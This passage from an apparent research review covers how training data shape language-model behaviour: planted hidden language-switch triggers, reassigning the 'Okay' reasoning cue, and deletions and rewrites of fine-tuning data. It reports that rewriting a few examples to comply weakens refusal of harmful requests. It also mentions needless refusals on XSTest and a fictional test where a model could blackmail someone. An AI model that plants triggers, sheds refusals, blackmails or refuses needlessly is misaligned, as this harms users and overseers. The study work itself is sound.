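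The narrower SmolLM3 edit left conversational uses of "okay" alone, so "chicken" never became a general word of agreement, but it still became a reasoning cue. Regularly appearing before reasoning was enough, without the everyday sense of "okay". Whether to call this a kind of meaning is mostly a question of terminology. The word's spelling and earlier sense matter much less than the text that follows it in training.

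The instruction experiment is weaker evidence on this point because it lacks the control. It also tests only a fixed phrase. A detailed instruction, such as one to check each step by substitution, combines many words that the model has seen in other combinations, and renaming a single phrase gives little evidence of how models handle such instructions.

### Triggers planted during pretraining

Developers have attached behaviour to particular strings before. CTRL, a 2019 language model that Wang and colleagues mention as a precursor, learned from texts with labels such as "Wikipedia" in front of them, so that users could later supply a label to get that kind of text. More recently, researchers have planted hidden but harmless triggers to study how they work.

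The best-studied examples are in the Gaperon models, a French-English family with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025, *Gaperon*). Their pretraining data contained two triggers, each a sequence of three Latin words. One makes the model switch from English to French, and the other makes it switch to German. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that the French trigger works 98.9% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model.

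The order of the three words hardly matters. Four of the five other orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, worked 70% of the time. Scrambling the nine tokens that make up the words almost eliminated the effect. The effect evidently requires each word to be intact, but not the exact phrase.

To find out how the trigger works inside the model, Kulumba and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model once with the trigger and once with the trigger's tokens corrupted, then copied the activations of a single component from the first run into the second. If LD is the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones, the component's contribution is

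recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) × 100%

A recovery of 100% means that restoring this one component brings back the whole switch to French. They describe three phases:

1. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, many attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, gather the trigger's words into the last position of the input. No single head contributes more than about 3%.
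2. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that does not look like French. Simple classifiers trained to tell French from English classify the text as English for much of the way, yet corrupting the last position at any layer stops the switch.
3. In the last layer, a feed-forward block turns the signal into a preference for French tokens. This step accounts for about 62% of the effect.

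The researchers suggest that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to the one that normally distinguishes French from English. This claim is less certain, because in many of those layers they could not find a stable direction for ordinary French either.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether the trigger uses its own machinery or the model's existing machinery for languages. They compared the real triggers with made-up Latin phrases of the same length and listed the ten attention heads that mattered most. They made a second list of the ten heads that mattered most when the preceding text was really in French or German. The overlap between two lists A and B is the Jaccard index:

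J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, or three to six shared heads out of ten. Chance would give less than 0.01. Disabling the shared heads made German text much harder for the models to predict, both after the trigger and after ordinary German. Disabling them made no clear difference for French in the two larger models, possibly because those models had trained on so much French that they default to it easily.

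The trigger seems to be mostly a new way of reaching an ability that the model already has. This would help explain why a modest number of edits can be enough, and why Kulumba and colleagues got only noisy results for the German trigger in a model that had seen very little German. The results for "Chicken" are consistent with this. At both run lengths, its MATH-500 accuracy was within two points of what the same model achieved with "Okay", and the edit added no new reasoning to the data. Wang and colleagues did not trace the attention heads behind "Chicken", but Lasnier and colleagues' method would apply. It would involve listing the heads that matter after "Chicken" and after "Okay" in the rename-mix model, and counting how many appear in both lists.

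## Removing a learned effect by deleting or reassigning its data

The run that gave "Chicken" its effect also removed "okay" from mid-training, so it tests whether the original cue depended on the documents that contained the word. After training on the rename mix, the model almost never opened an answer with "Okay". Wang and colleagues found that the word's probability after the prompt and a blank line fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. But when they supplied the word themselves, it still had its effect, with accuracy on MATH-500 at 38.3%, compared with 31.9% in the model trained on the base mix.

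Accuracy without a cue also rose, from 13.8% to 23.3%, so the higher score with "Okay" doesn't mean that deletion improved the cue. The advantage of "Okay" over no cue shrank slightly, from 18.1 points to 15.0. The rise in accuracy without a cue may be related to how the edited model starts its answers without a supplied opening. It began 40% of them with a worked solution, compared with 31% for the base-mix model, and "To" replaced "Answer" as its most likely first word after a blank line. Wang and colleagues caution that this change accompanies the gain but doesn't establish its cause.

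Ten times as much training without the word made little difference. Accuracy with "Okay" was 75.1% after the full-length run on the rename mix, compared with 75.4% for the developers' unedited checkpoint at the end of mid-training. So the cue's effect did not depend on the word appearing in mid-training.

### Why deletion changes the likelihood more than the effect

Section by section, the training objective treats writing a cue and responding to it as separate predictions. For a document with tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, the loss is

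L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Let h be the text before a place where "okay" used to stand. In the renamed document, the next word is "chicken", so the loss includes −log p(chicken | h). The model computes its probabilities from a raw score z for every token, and the derivative of this term with respect to the score of "okay" is

∂/∂z(okay) [−log p(chicken | h)] = p(okay | h)

The derivative is positive, so each training step lowers the score of "okay", though by less as the word's probability approaches zero. The same happens wherever the model might have written "okay" but the training text has another word.

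A different term, −log p(y | h, okay), trains what the model writes after "okay". This term enters the loss only when a document contains the word. The rename mix has no such documents, so training on it can change the continuation only indirectly, through the weights the model uses for every word.

The standard cue already improved accuracy at the end of pretraining, in both the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and the smaller one, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why its effect survives. But the model's most likely continuation of "Okay" still changed from "so I'm not sure" to "let's see", although no document in the rename mix has "okay" followed by anything. The model must have carried over something it learned from other text, probably from traces that open with "Chicken" or "Alright".

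A researcher who only sampled ordinary answers after this edit would find no "Okay" and might conclude that the cue was gone. They would need to use prefilling to find out whether the effect was gone too.

### How long a deleted effect might last

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, studied the same separation in small models trained on sequences from an artificial grammar, which let them control everything the models learned. In the main experiment, each symbol could expand into any of six pairs of simpler symbols, which acted as synonyms. The researchers then deleted three of the six pairs and continued training on sequences that used only the remaining three.

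The models soon stopped producing the deleted pairs. But when a deleted pair appeared in the context, they still interpreted it correctly and used it to predict what came next. This ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two kinds of forgetting also responded differently to the learning rate η. The researchers used the Adam optimiser, which moves each weight by roughly η at every step. If the steps all go the same way, a weight travels a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, it travels only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance d is therefore

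- d/η under steady pressure in one direction
- (d/η)² under random movement.

At three learning rates, the loss of output fitted the first rule and the loss of understanding fitted the second. Luo, Lee and colleagues infer that training on the restricted data actively suppresses the deleted pairs in the model's output, while the model's ability to interpret them gradually declines as noise accumulates.

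They found much the same with natural language. Within the first 100 steps of training on English alone, a model trained on English and French passages stopped writing French well. Its ability to use French text to predict English text started to decline only after about 100 steps. If the researchers brought French back before that point, the model recovered it immediately, but if they brought it back later, the model relearned it much less well. In larger models trained to write code, the two abilities declined at different times only in some cases.

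These results suggest that the effect of "Okay" would eventually fade if training continued long enough without the word. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, can speed this up. In the grammar experiments, strong enough decay erased the deleted knowledge after roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. For Olmo-3-7B, with λ = 0.1 and a starting η of 2.07 × 10⁻⁴, this gives about 48,000 steps. Even the full-length run was slightly shorter than that, and its learning rate fell during training, so neither run was clearly long enough. The estimate is very rough, because the models differ greatly and training on the traces continued to reinforce much of what the cue relies on.

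### Attaching the word to something else

After deletion, the loss has no terms for what follows "Okay", so no new continuation competes with the old one. The redirect mix adds these terms by replacing the label "Question:" with "Okay,", which is then always followed by a question.

After training on this mix, accuracy when the answer opens with "Okay" fell to 0.2% on MATH-500 and 0.1% on GSM8K. On the factorisation problem from the previous section, the model ignores the given expression, writes a new question about the first step in solving 2x + 3 = 5x − 4, answers it and stops after 35 tokens. It solves the original problem when its answer opens with "Chicken".

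Other openings kept their effect. Accuracy was 40.1% with "Chicken", 40.2% with "Hmm" and 40.1% with "Alright", compared with 26.7% with no cue. The edit therefore didn't damage the model's mathematical ability. It gave "Okay" a different strong effect rather than making it neutral, because a neutral word would leave accuracy near the no-cue score.

After renaming "Alright" to "Duck", Wang and colleagues reassigned "Alright" too. For Olmo-3-7B, they changed the label "Answer:" to "Alright," in a collection of flashcards, where the label comes before a one-letter answer at the end of each document. For SmolLM3-3B, they again relabelled questions. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH-500 when each word follows a blank line.

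| Model and word | Unedited data | Word renamed | Word reassigned | No cue, word reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 | 26.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, "Alright" | 31.5 | 37.1 | 6.5 | 25.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B, "Okay", 0.55% traces | 19.3 | 19.0 | 1.8 | 6.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B, "Okay", 10% traces | 25.1 | 25.9 | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B, "Alright", 10% traces | 24.6 | 25.3 | 1.6 | 7.6 |

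In every case the word kept its effect after renaming, but after reassignment the score with the word fell below the no-cue score. Because the edited SmolLM3 runs covered all of the model's reasoning traces, it was never trained on a trace that opened with "Okay", yet the cue worked as well as in the unedited model. Its effect must have come from other uses of "okay", from traces with other openings, or from both.

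All of these reassignments came on top of a renaming, so the old and new uses never competed in the same data, and it isn't clear whether reassignment would work by itself. Judging by the counts for SmolLM3 with 10% traces, it might, at least after a blank line. The researchers changed 23,856 question labels, while the traces originally had 2,238 paragraphs that opened with "Okay,". If both had stayed in the data, questions would have followed "Okay," in about 91% of those places. But a paragraph inside a reasoning trace may resemble the test situation more than a question in a web page does, so one would have to train on that mix to find out.

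### The same word in another position

The reassigned SmolLM3 model still reasons after "Okay" if the word comes right after the marker that opens its reasoning traces. On the mix with 10% traces, accuracy was 25.0% with "Okay" right after the marker, 24.7% with "Chicken" there, and 2.4% with "Okay" after a blank line.

The redirect edit changed labels only at the start of ordinary paragraphs, so the model learned what follows "Okay" in that context. There was little reason for this to carry over to the position after the marker, where "Okay" had always introduced something else. The unedited model already treated the two positions very differently, giving "Okay" a probability of 0.89 after the marker and 0.003 after a blank line.

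The marker probably accounts for part of the 25.0%, since it already made the unedited model reason to some extent after "Chicken". Testing the marker without any word would show how much "Okay" still adds.

In Olmo-3-7B, the effect of the redirect edit depended just as much on the position of "Okay". When the prompt was "The recipe is simple" followed by a blank line and "Okay", the edited model continued with a question about the first step in the recipe. When "Okay" followed "Dinner was almost ready" in the same paragraph, it wrote that someone was going to get the last of the vegetables. The model also kept the conversational use of "Okay", although the edited data contained no examples of it.

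The renaming removed the model's tendency to write "Okay", and the reassignment removed its tendency to reason after "Okay" at the start of a paragraph. Neither removed the ability to reason, the effect of other openings or, in SmolLM3, the effect of "Okay" after the marker. Anyone who wants to remove a cue completely would need to test it in each position where it might occur.

### Earlier deletion and swap experiments

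Researchers were deleting and swapping training data well before the work on reasoning cues. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT from scratch several times, varying how often particular verb forms occurred in the training data. Frequency affected whether BERT chose the right verb form for a subject, but BERT also often chose correctly for subject-verb pairs that never occurred together in training. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment mentioned earlier, which removed 30% of the pretraining data, to study how a model's knowledge of a fact depends on documents that mention its key terms. Also in 2023, Biderman and colleagues swapped masculine and feminine pronouns late in pretraining to study gender bias.

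### Deleting the documents behind a fact

Nadkarni and colleagues investigated both of the later questions with the recipe described above, using the 1- and 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 models. Each fact pairs two names in one of 12 relations, such as a capital and its country or a product and its maker. They targeted newly learned facts at two points in each model's training and repeated each run five times.

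Replacing every document that mentioned both names lowered accuracy but left it 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common answer for the relation. Only replacing every document that mentioned either name lowered accuracy to the baseline.

The reverse experiment replaced 1.3–9.9% of the documents, and the model learned many more of the facts early, though not all of them. This makes it less likely that the first result came from general harm caused by editing, since such harm would not make a model learn facts sooner.

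The control mentioned earlier, accuracy on the facts the researchers had not targeted, is useful but not very strict. It includes facts the model had not learned, on which accuracy has little room to fall, and facts it had learned long before, which may be harder to disrupt than newly learned ones. A stricter control would use facts that the model learned at the same time as the targeted ones but whose documents stayed in the data.

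### Deleting the documents behind an answer

Nadkarni and colleagues used exam questions from MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and SciQ, which has science questions. For each question, they replaced the 1,000 documents that BM25 or dense retrieval ranked highest. The table shows accuracy in per cent on questions the model had just learned, averaged over three runs.

| Documents replaced | MMLU, 1B | MMLU, 7B | SciQ, 1B | SciQ, 7B |
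|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 84.8 | 89.8 | 80.6 |
| Highest-ranked by BM25 | 76.0 | 46.8 | 48.3 | 50.6 |
| Highest-ranked by dense retrieval | 86.0 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 55.0 |
| Majority baseline | 26.9 | 26.9 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

As with the facts, accuracy fell but stayed well above the baseline. Stopping the list too early does not seem to explain the gap, since exploratory runs with 2,000 documents per question gave almost the same results.

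BM25 had the larger effect in each of these four settings, but it also removed more text (16–26% of the tokens, compared with 10–14% for dense retrieval), so the size of the edit may explain part of the difference. Relevance probably matters too, since GPT-5 judged samples of the retrieved documents and found BM25's more relevant on every dataset. However, the share of documents with enough information to answer the question ranged from only 10% to 61% across datasets and search methods.

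Adding documents worked here as well, especially for the larger model. On SciQ questions that the larger model would otherwise have learned later, moving forward the documents that BM25 retrieved raised accuracy from 11.9% to 59.4%, and moving forward those that dense retrieval found raised it to 49.6%. The starting score is below chance because the researchers chose questions that the original model still got wrong at that point. In the smaller model, the documents from dense retrieval made no clear difference on MMLU.

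### Swapping pronouns to reduce gender bias

The experiment on gender bias is closer to reassignment than to deletion, because it keeps the documents and changes what they associate with a profession. Nadkarni and colleagues used WinoBias, a set of 783 pairs of sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". The two sentences in a pair differ only in the gender of the pronoun, and the model has to choose which person the pronoun refers to. The measure of bias is

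bias = accuracy with the stereotyped pronoun − accuracy with the other pronoun

The researchers selected pairs that a model answered correctly with the stereotyped pronoun and incorrectly with the other. They then found training documents that mention the professions in those pairs and changed the stereotyped pronouns to the opposite gender. They used a grammatical parser to help decide, for example, whether "his" should become "her" or "hers".

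Bias fell in both models, for professions stereotyped as male and for those stereotyped as female. It fell more in the smaller model, which had started out more biased. The edits did not require the pronoun to refer to the person with that profession, so a fairly crude change in associations was enough to reduce bias.

Each set had only 18 to 91 sentence pairs, and the retraining covered only a short period early in training. A model trained to completion might relearn the bias from later, unedited documents. Still, the result agrees with the earlier study by Biderman and colleagues, who made a similar change to an older family of models much later in training.

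### Why learning survives deletion

Several things could explain why a model still knows a fact after losing the documents that seem to teach it:

- It learned part of the fact from earlier data.
- Other passages express the same fact in words that the search did not match.
- It generalises from similar words or names.
- It infers the fact from several documents, none of which states it.

A model may also guess well without knowing the fact, for instance by choosing an Iranian city for a person with a Persian name.

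Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, designed an experiment that separates some of these. They continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on Persian text from which they had removed different kinds of sentences about 500 facts. They then tested the model on those facts in Persian, with four wrong answers chosen to be close to the right one. Any knowledge of a fact should come from the Persian data or the earlier English data, and the researchers could edit the Persian data freely.

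| Persian training data | Text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | – | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that mention both subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Subject's sentences replaced by neutral ones | 8.09% | 28.0% |
| Without random sentences that mention neither | 7.79% | 47.2% |
| No Persian training | – | 26.0% |

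Removing random sentences had no clear effect, so the lower scores come from what the other edits removed, not how much. The difference between the second and third rows suggests that the model also learned from the context left in the data. When only the sentences mentioning both the subject and the object were removed, the model still got 30.1% of facts right in Persian that it got wrong in English, so it is unlikely to have transferred them from English. Removing every sentence about the subject lowered the figure to 24.4%, about the same as for the model with no Persian training. Oji and colleagues think the model had pieced these facts together from neighbouring sentences, one mentioning the subject and another the object.

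Earlier data account for some of what remained. Among facts that the model knew in English, it got 39.9% right in Persian even without any Persian sentence about the subject, compared with 27.5% for the model with no Persian training. This transfer was negligible for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English data and reached 51% for those with 1 million to 10 million.

Guessing also affected the scores. When the researchers chose the wrong answers at random from the same relation, the model trained without the subject's sentences scored 42.4% instead of 32.4%. A deletion experiment with easy wrong answers would therefore overstate how much knowledge survives the deletion.

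The neutral replacements kept the subject's name in the data but put it in sentences without the facts. This lowered accuracy more than removing the name altogether. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model built a shallow Persian representation of the name, which weakened the name's link to what the model knew in English. They also consider that repetitive sentences may harm a model in general. If the first explanation is right, new uses of the name displaced old knowledge, much as questions displaced reasoning after "Okay" in the redirect mix.

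Inference across documents is the hardest to establish, but *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for it from Wikipedia. The paper compares models with ones retrained without particular articles, and checks whether the retrained models can still predict facts specific to those articles. It counts a fact as "inferred" if the retrained model's truth ratio, the likelihood of the correct answer divided by that of plausible wrong ones, is above 1. This may count too many facts as inferred, because a program decided which facts were specific to one article and could have missed a paraphrase in another. A model can also reach a ratio above 1 by guessing well.

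### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts that a further edit would remove what the first one left behind.

| Explanation | Further edit | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier data | Restart before the model has met the fact, and delete from there | Learning disappears only with the earlier start |
| Paraphrases | Also remove passages that state the fact in other words | Learning disappears from the same starting point |
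| Similar words or names | Also remove the terms that the model represents most similarly | Learning falls although all other text about the fact remains |
| Inference across documents | Leave each intermediate fact in or take it out | Learning falls when any link in the chain is missing |

For each further edit, a matched control would remove the same amount of unrelated text, as Oji and colleagues did.

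It would be a mistake to try these edits only one at a time. If two sources are each enough to teach the fact, removing either one will change little, and the researcher may wrongly rule out both. For "Okay", the two main candidates are its uses in pretraining and the similar openings in mid-training. Let G be the cue's advantage over no cue, with the first subscript equal to 1 if the researcher removes "okay" from pretraining and the second equal to 1 if the researcher removes "Alright", "Hmm" and similar openings from the traces. All four runs would use mid-training data without "okay". The redundancy between the sources is then

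(G₀₀ − G₁₁) − [(G₀₀ − G₁₀) + (G₀₀ − G₀₁)]

Suppose the advantage is 15 points with neither further edit, 13 without the earlier uses, 12 without the similar openings, and 1 without either. Separately, the edits reduce the advantage by 2 and 3 points, but together they reduce it by 14. The redundancy is 14 − (2 + 3) = 9 points, so most of the effect could have come from either source.

The replacement for "okay" would also matter in such a design. If the traces still opened with "Chicken", the model might learn that any short opening word introduces reasoning, and apply this to "Okay". It would be cleaner to cut the opening word and start every trace with the sentence after it.

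Removing "okay" from the pretraining data would take the most compute, because researchers would have to repeat pretraining from the start. Training a smaller model from scratch would take far less, but that model could hardly solve the mathematics problems. Researchers could still measure how likely the smaller model is to continue "Okay" with "let's see", and whether that likelihood changes when they remove the word, the similar openings or both. That would show where the model learned to associate "Okay" with thinking aloud, but not whether the association is enough to improve its answers.

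## Deleting, reweighting and rewriting fine-tuning examples

Fine-tuning data are much easier to experiment on than pretraining data. Each example is a short pair, a prompt x and a response y, and the standard loss covers only the response:

ℓ(x, y) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The prompt serves only as context, so a researcher can change the response and leave the prompt as it was. Fine-tuning runs are also short. Luo and colleagues trained for 500 steps, on 64,000 examples in batches of 128, so they could repeat the run for every edit on four models.

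Let g be the gradient of the loss on one example, and g̃ the gradient on the same example with a rewritten response. Compared with the unedited run, deleting the example removes g, doubling its weight adds another g, and rewriting its response replaces g with g̃.

Rewriting will often have the largest effect of these edits, because training changes a model most on text to which the model gives a low probability. The derivative of −log p with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The derivative therefore has a size of 0.1 for an original token with probability 0.9, but 0.99 if the rewritten response has a token with probability 0.01 in the same place. Because of this, a large effect from rewriting is no evidence that a researcher chose the right examples, so Luo and colleagues also rewrote randomly chosen ones.

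### Three edits to the same examples

Luo and colleagues ranked the 64,000 examples by their estimated influence on the average log-probability of a response that declines to answer, using 300 unanswerable questions. They took the top 1,600 and bottom 1,600 examples, each 2.5% of the data. The formula predicts that the top-ranked examples make the model decline more often and the bottom-ranked ones less often.

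In one top-ranked example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland and is told that she is fictional. In a bottom-ranked one, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know" and gets a comparison anyway.

For each set, the researchers retrained the model after deleting the examples, doubling their weight, or replacing their responses. The replacements came from 80 general refusals or from 20 offers to help that don't answer the question. The researchers did the same with random sets of 1,600 examples and kept the order of the data fixed.

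Deleting and doubling examples had weak, inconsistent effects, as described earlier, and did not reliably work better than making the same edits to random examples. Trying other weights and sets of 800 and 3,200 examples did not reveal a consistent pattern either. Rewriting examples succeeded in both increasing and decreasing the behaviour, and its effect generally grew with the number of examples. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the researchers rewrote responses so that they declined to answer.

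| Model | No edit | Random examples | Top-ranked | Bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The models also declined some questions they could have answered. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were justified fell from 77% to 68–71%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. The improvement was largest on questions with no known answer and questions with a false premise, the kinds the researchers had used for the ranking. On questions that leave out necessary context, the selected examples were often less effective than random ones, so the models had not just learned to decline everything.

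The ranking is useful partly because it finds examples that rewriting can still change. When the researchers instead used a probe to select examples that the model represents as unanswerable, rewriting them to encourage answering worked about as well as using the ranking. Rewriting them to encourage abstention worked much less well, probably because many already contained abstentions. Rankings from the smallest model also worked for the other three models, which would save a lot of computation if the result holds more widely.

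### Refusing harmful requests

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. WildJailbreak and HarmBench contain harmful requests, and XSTest measures whether a model also refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Edit | Examples | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
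| Rewrite to refuse | Top-ranked | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite to refuse | Bottom-ranked | 0.831 | 0.838 | 0.368 |
| Rewrite to refuse | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewrite to comply | Top-ranked | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite to comply | Bottom-ranked | 0.471 | 0.584 | 0.420 |
| Rewrite to comply | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |
| Double the weight | Top-ranked | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
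| Delete | Top-ranked | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
| Delete | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.600 |

Rewriting the top-ranked examples as refusals made the model safer on WildJailbreak but cut its XSTest score from 0.516 to 0.252. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to needless refusals, which is probably right. But the score can't measure only needless refusals, because it fell to the same 0.252 when the rewritten examples encouraged compliance.

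Choosing the examples carefully doesn't always matter. On WildJailbreak, random examples rewritten to comply did almost as much damage as the top-ranked ones (0.346 and 0.334, respectively), but on HarmBench the top-ranked examples did much more. A few examples are apparently enough to weaken refusal, at least at this early stage of fine-tuning.

### Leverage and origin

It is tempting to conclude that the examples with the largest effect when rewritten are the ones that taught the model to abstain or refuse. To see why this doesn't follow, split the effect of rewriting into two parts:

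B(rewritten) − B(original) = [B(deleted) − B(original)] + [B(rewritten) − B(deleted)]

The first bracket measures how much the behaviour depended on the original responses, given the rest of the data, and the second measures the effect of training on the new responses. Rewriting the top-ranked examples for HarmBench so that the responses comply lowered the score from 0.841 to 0.416, a change of −0.425. Deleting those examples changed the score by only −0.016, less than deleting random examples did. The remaining −0.409 comes from the new responses.

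Rewriting therefore shows where new responses can change the model's behaviour, but little about where that behaviour came from. Even if a model had learned all of its refusal behaviour before fine-tuning, rewritten examples could still make it stop refusing. The same applies to the redirect mix, the pretraining counterpart of this edit. Attaching "Okay" to questions stopped the word from working as a reasoning cue but did not show how it had become one.

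Deletion has the opposite weakness. A small first bracket may mean that the examples taught nothing, or that other examples taught the same thing.

### Small edits to documents

In *Infusion* (2026), Rosser, Kirk and colleagues used influence estimates to design small edits to existing training documents, trying to change a model's behaviour. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, editing 100 of 45,000 training images could be about as effective as adding a few explicit examples of the target behaviour. Edits designed for one type of network also affected another type.

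The results for language models were weaker. In preliminary experiments, the method mostly amplified behaviours that the model had already learned. Luo and colleagues add that the effects diminish with longer training. Images may be easier to edit this way because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, while words can't. A small edit to a document also leaves most of its text unchanged, so the model still learns most of what it would have learned from the original.

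### When filtering makes no difference

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee, working with Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tested whether a developer can remove an unwanted behaviour by finding and deleting the fine-tuning examples responsible for it. They took Olmo-3-7B from the checkpoint at the end of mid-training and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the Olmo developers' own data. To save computation, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

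They chose seven behaviours that differed between the checkpoint and the fine-tuned model:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- mentioning ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else.

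For each behaviour, one study ranked the fine-tuning examples with a probe, an influence function, a comparison of activations and a language model acting as judge. It then removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and scored it on 100 questions. Refusal was the only behaviour for which removing the selected examples worked better than removing random ones.

The hardest result to explain away concerns how often the model tells users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contain "valid" along with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". The researchers removed 50 times as many examples, chosen for this behaviour, but the model still showed it as often as before.

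To check whether the ranking methods work, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove. Training on such advice is known to make a model give harmful answers on other subjects too.

| How the researchers chose what to remove | Risky examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
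| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The judge found nearly all the risky examples and the probe found most. The influence function did little better than chance at reducing the behaviour, even though it removed more risky examples than the comparison of activations did. So at least two of the methods can find a distinct source when there is one. This test is easier than the main experiment, though, because the risky examples made up half the data and each method removed exactly as many examples as there were risky ones.

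Other runs suggest that the seven behaviours mostly have no distinct source in the fine-tuning data. When the researchers fine-tuned the checkpoint only on programming problems, nearly all the behaviours still appeared, although bold type and talk of valid feelings were less common, and refusal did not increase. Refusal returned when they added the quarter of the data that the judge or probe had linked to it, so those examples evidently can teach the model to refuse.

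Rosser and Lee think that mid-training had already taught the model most of these behaviours as part of acting like an assistant, and that almost any fine-tuning data brings them out together. The mid-training data include Tülu 3, a collection of assistant conversations from which the developers later drew much of their fine-tuning data. Starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay", without any fine-tuning, also made it behave more like the fine-tuned model. This eliminated the difference between the two models for some behaviours but had no effect on refusal.

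If they are right, filtering should work better from a checkpoint that has not been through mid-training. It did work somewhat better, particularly for valid feelings when the researchers removed 10% of the data. But the model needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant, and most of the same behaviours still appeared. So their other explanation could still be true, which is that many fine-tuning examples each teach a little of the behaviour in ways no filter detects.

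The small scale of the fine-tuning limits these conclusions. By Rosser and Lee's measure, the checkpoint gave usable assistant answers 14.5% of the time, their fine-tuned model 49%, and the developers' released model 98%. Some of the apparent change in behaviour must therefore be a change in how often the model gives usable answers. A full fine-tuning run might also teach some behaviours more specifically.

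The researchers also edited the examples by removing the asterisks that mark bold type, but the model used bold just as often. This result is less secure than the others. In a quick replication posted in reply, a reader found that removing bold did reduce the model's use of it when the examples were better chosen, and that the original checkpoint already used bold far more often than Rosser and Lee had measured.

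Deletion clearly works in some cases. Kowal and colleagues found that removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced malicious behaviour in every dataset they tried, and Goodfire had similar success with harmful compliance. In Kowal and colleagues' datasets, the behaviour came from narrow harmful material. Deletion seems to work when a limited group of examples teaches the model to do something it otherwise would not.

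Refusal fits this pattern too, although deleting the examples that Luo and colleagues linked to it had little effect. They deleted only 2.5% of the data and chose the examples by influence. Rosser and Lee removed four to ten times that share and had the most success when they chose examples with the probe and the judge.

### Dropping a prompt or replacing its response

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) compares deleting supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples with rewriting them, using the same prompts. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's data, paired with either responses from a newer Gemini model or the responses Olmo's developers had used, which came from other models.

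One behaviour studied was date confusion, where a model doubts that it is really 2026 when asked to summarise documents from that year. The confusion persisted after fine-tuning on Gemini's responses but not after fine-tuning on Olmo's responses to the same prompts, so the difference must come from the responses.

For 734 of the prompts, either Gemini's or Olmo's response mentions a date. A model trained on Gemini's responses to those prompts and Olmo's responses to the rest was confused about the date. When the responses were swapped, it was not. But dropping the 734 prompts and training on Gemini's responses to all the others had almost no effect on the confusion.

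Google DeepMind describes these prompts as both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. For tracing a behaviour to its source, "necessary" is too strong, because Gemini's responses to the other prompts were enough to confuse the model. Olmo's responses must have prevented the confusion by showing the model how to handle dates.

They found the same contrast with 540 role-play prompts and a fictional test in which a model could blackmail someone. Many other small sets of Gemini's responses also had an effect on blackmail, including one with only 89 prompts, so the behaviour seems to have several possible sources.

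It isn't clear how the model learned the behaviour from the other responses. The model may have inferred what kind of assistant would write them, or generalised from mild instances that the filter missed. Subliminal learning, in which traits pass between copies of a model, is a less likely explanation because the two Gemini models started from different weights.

### When harmless examples strengthen a behaviour

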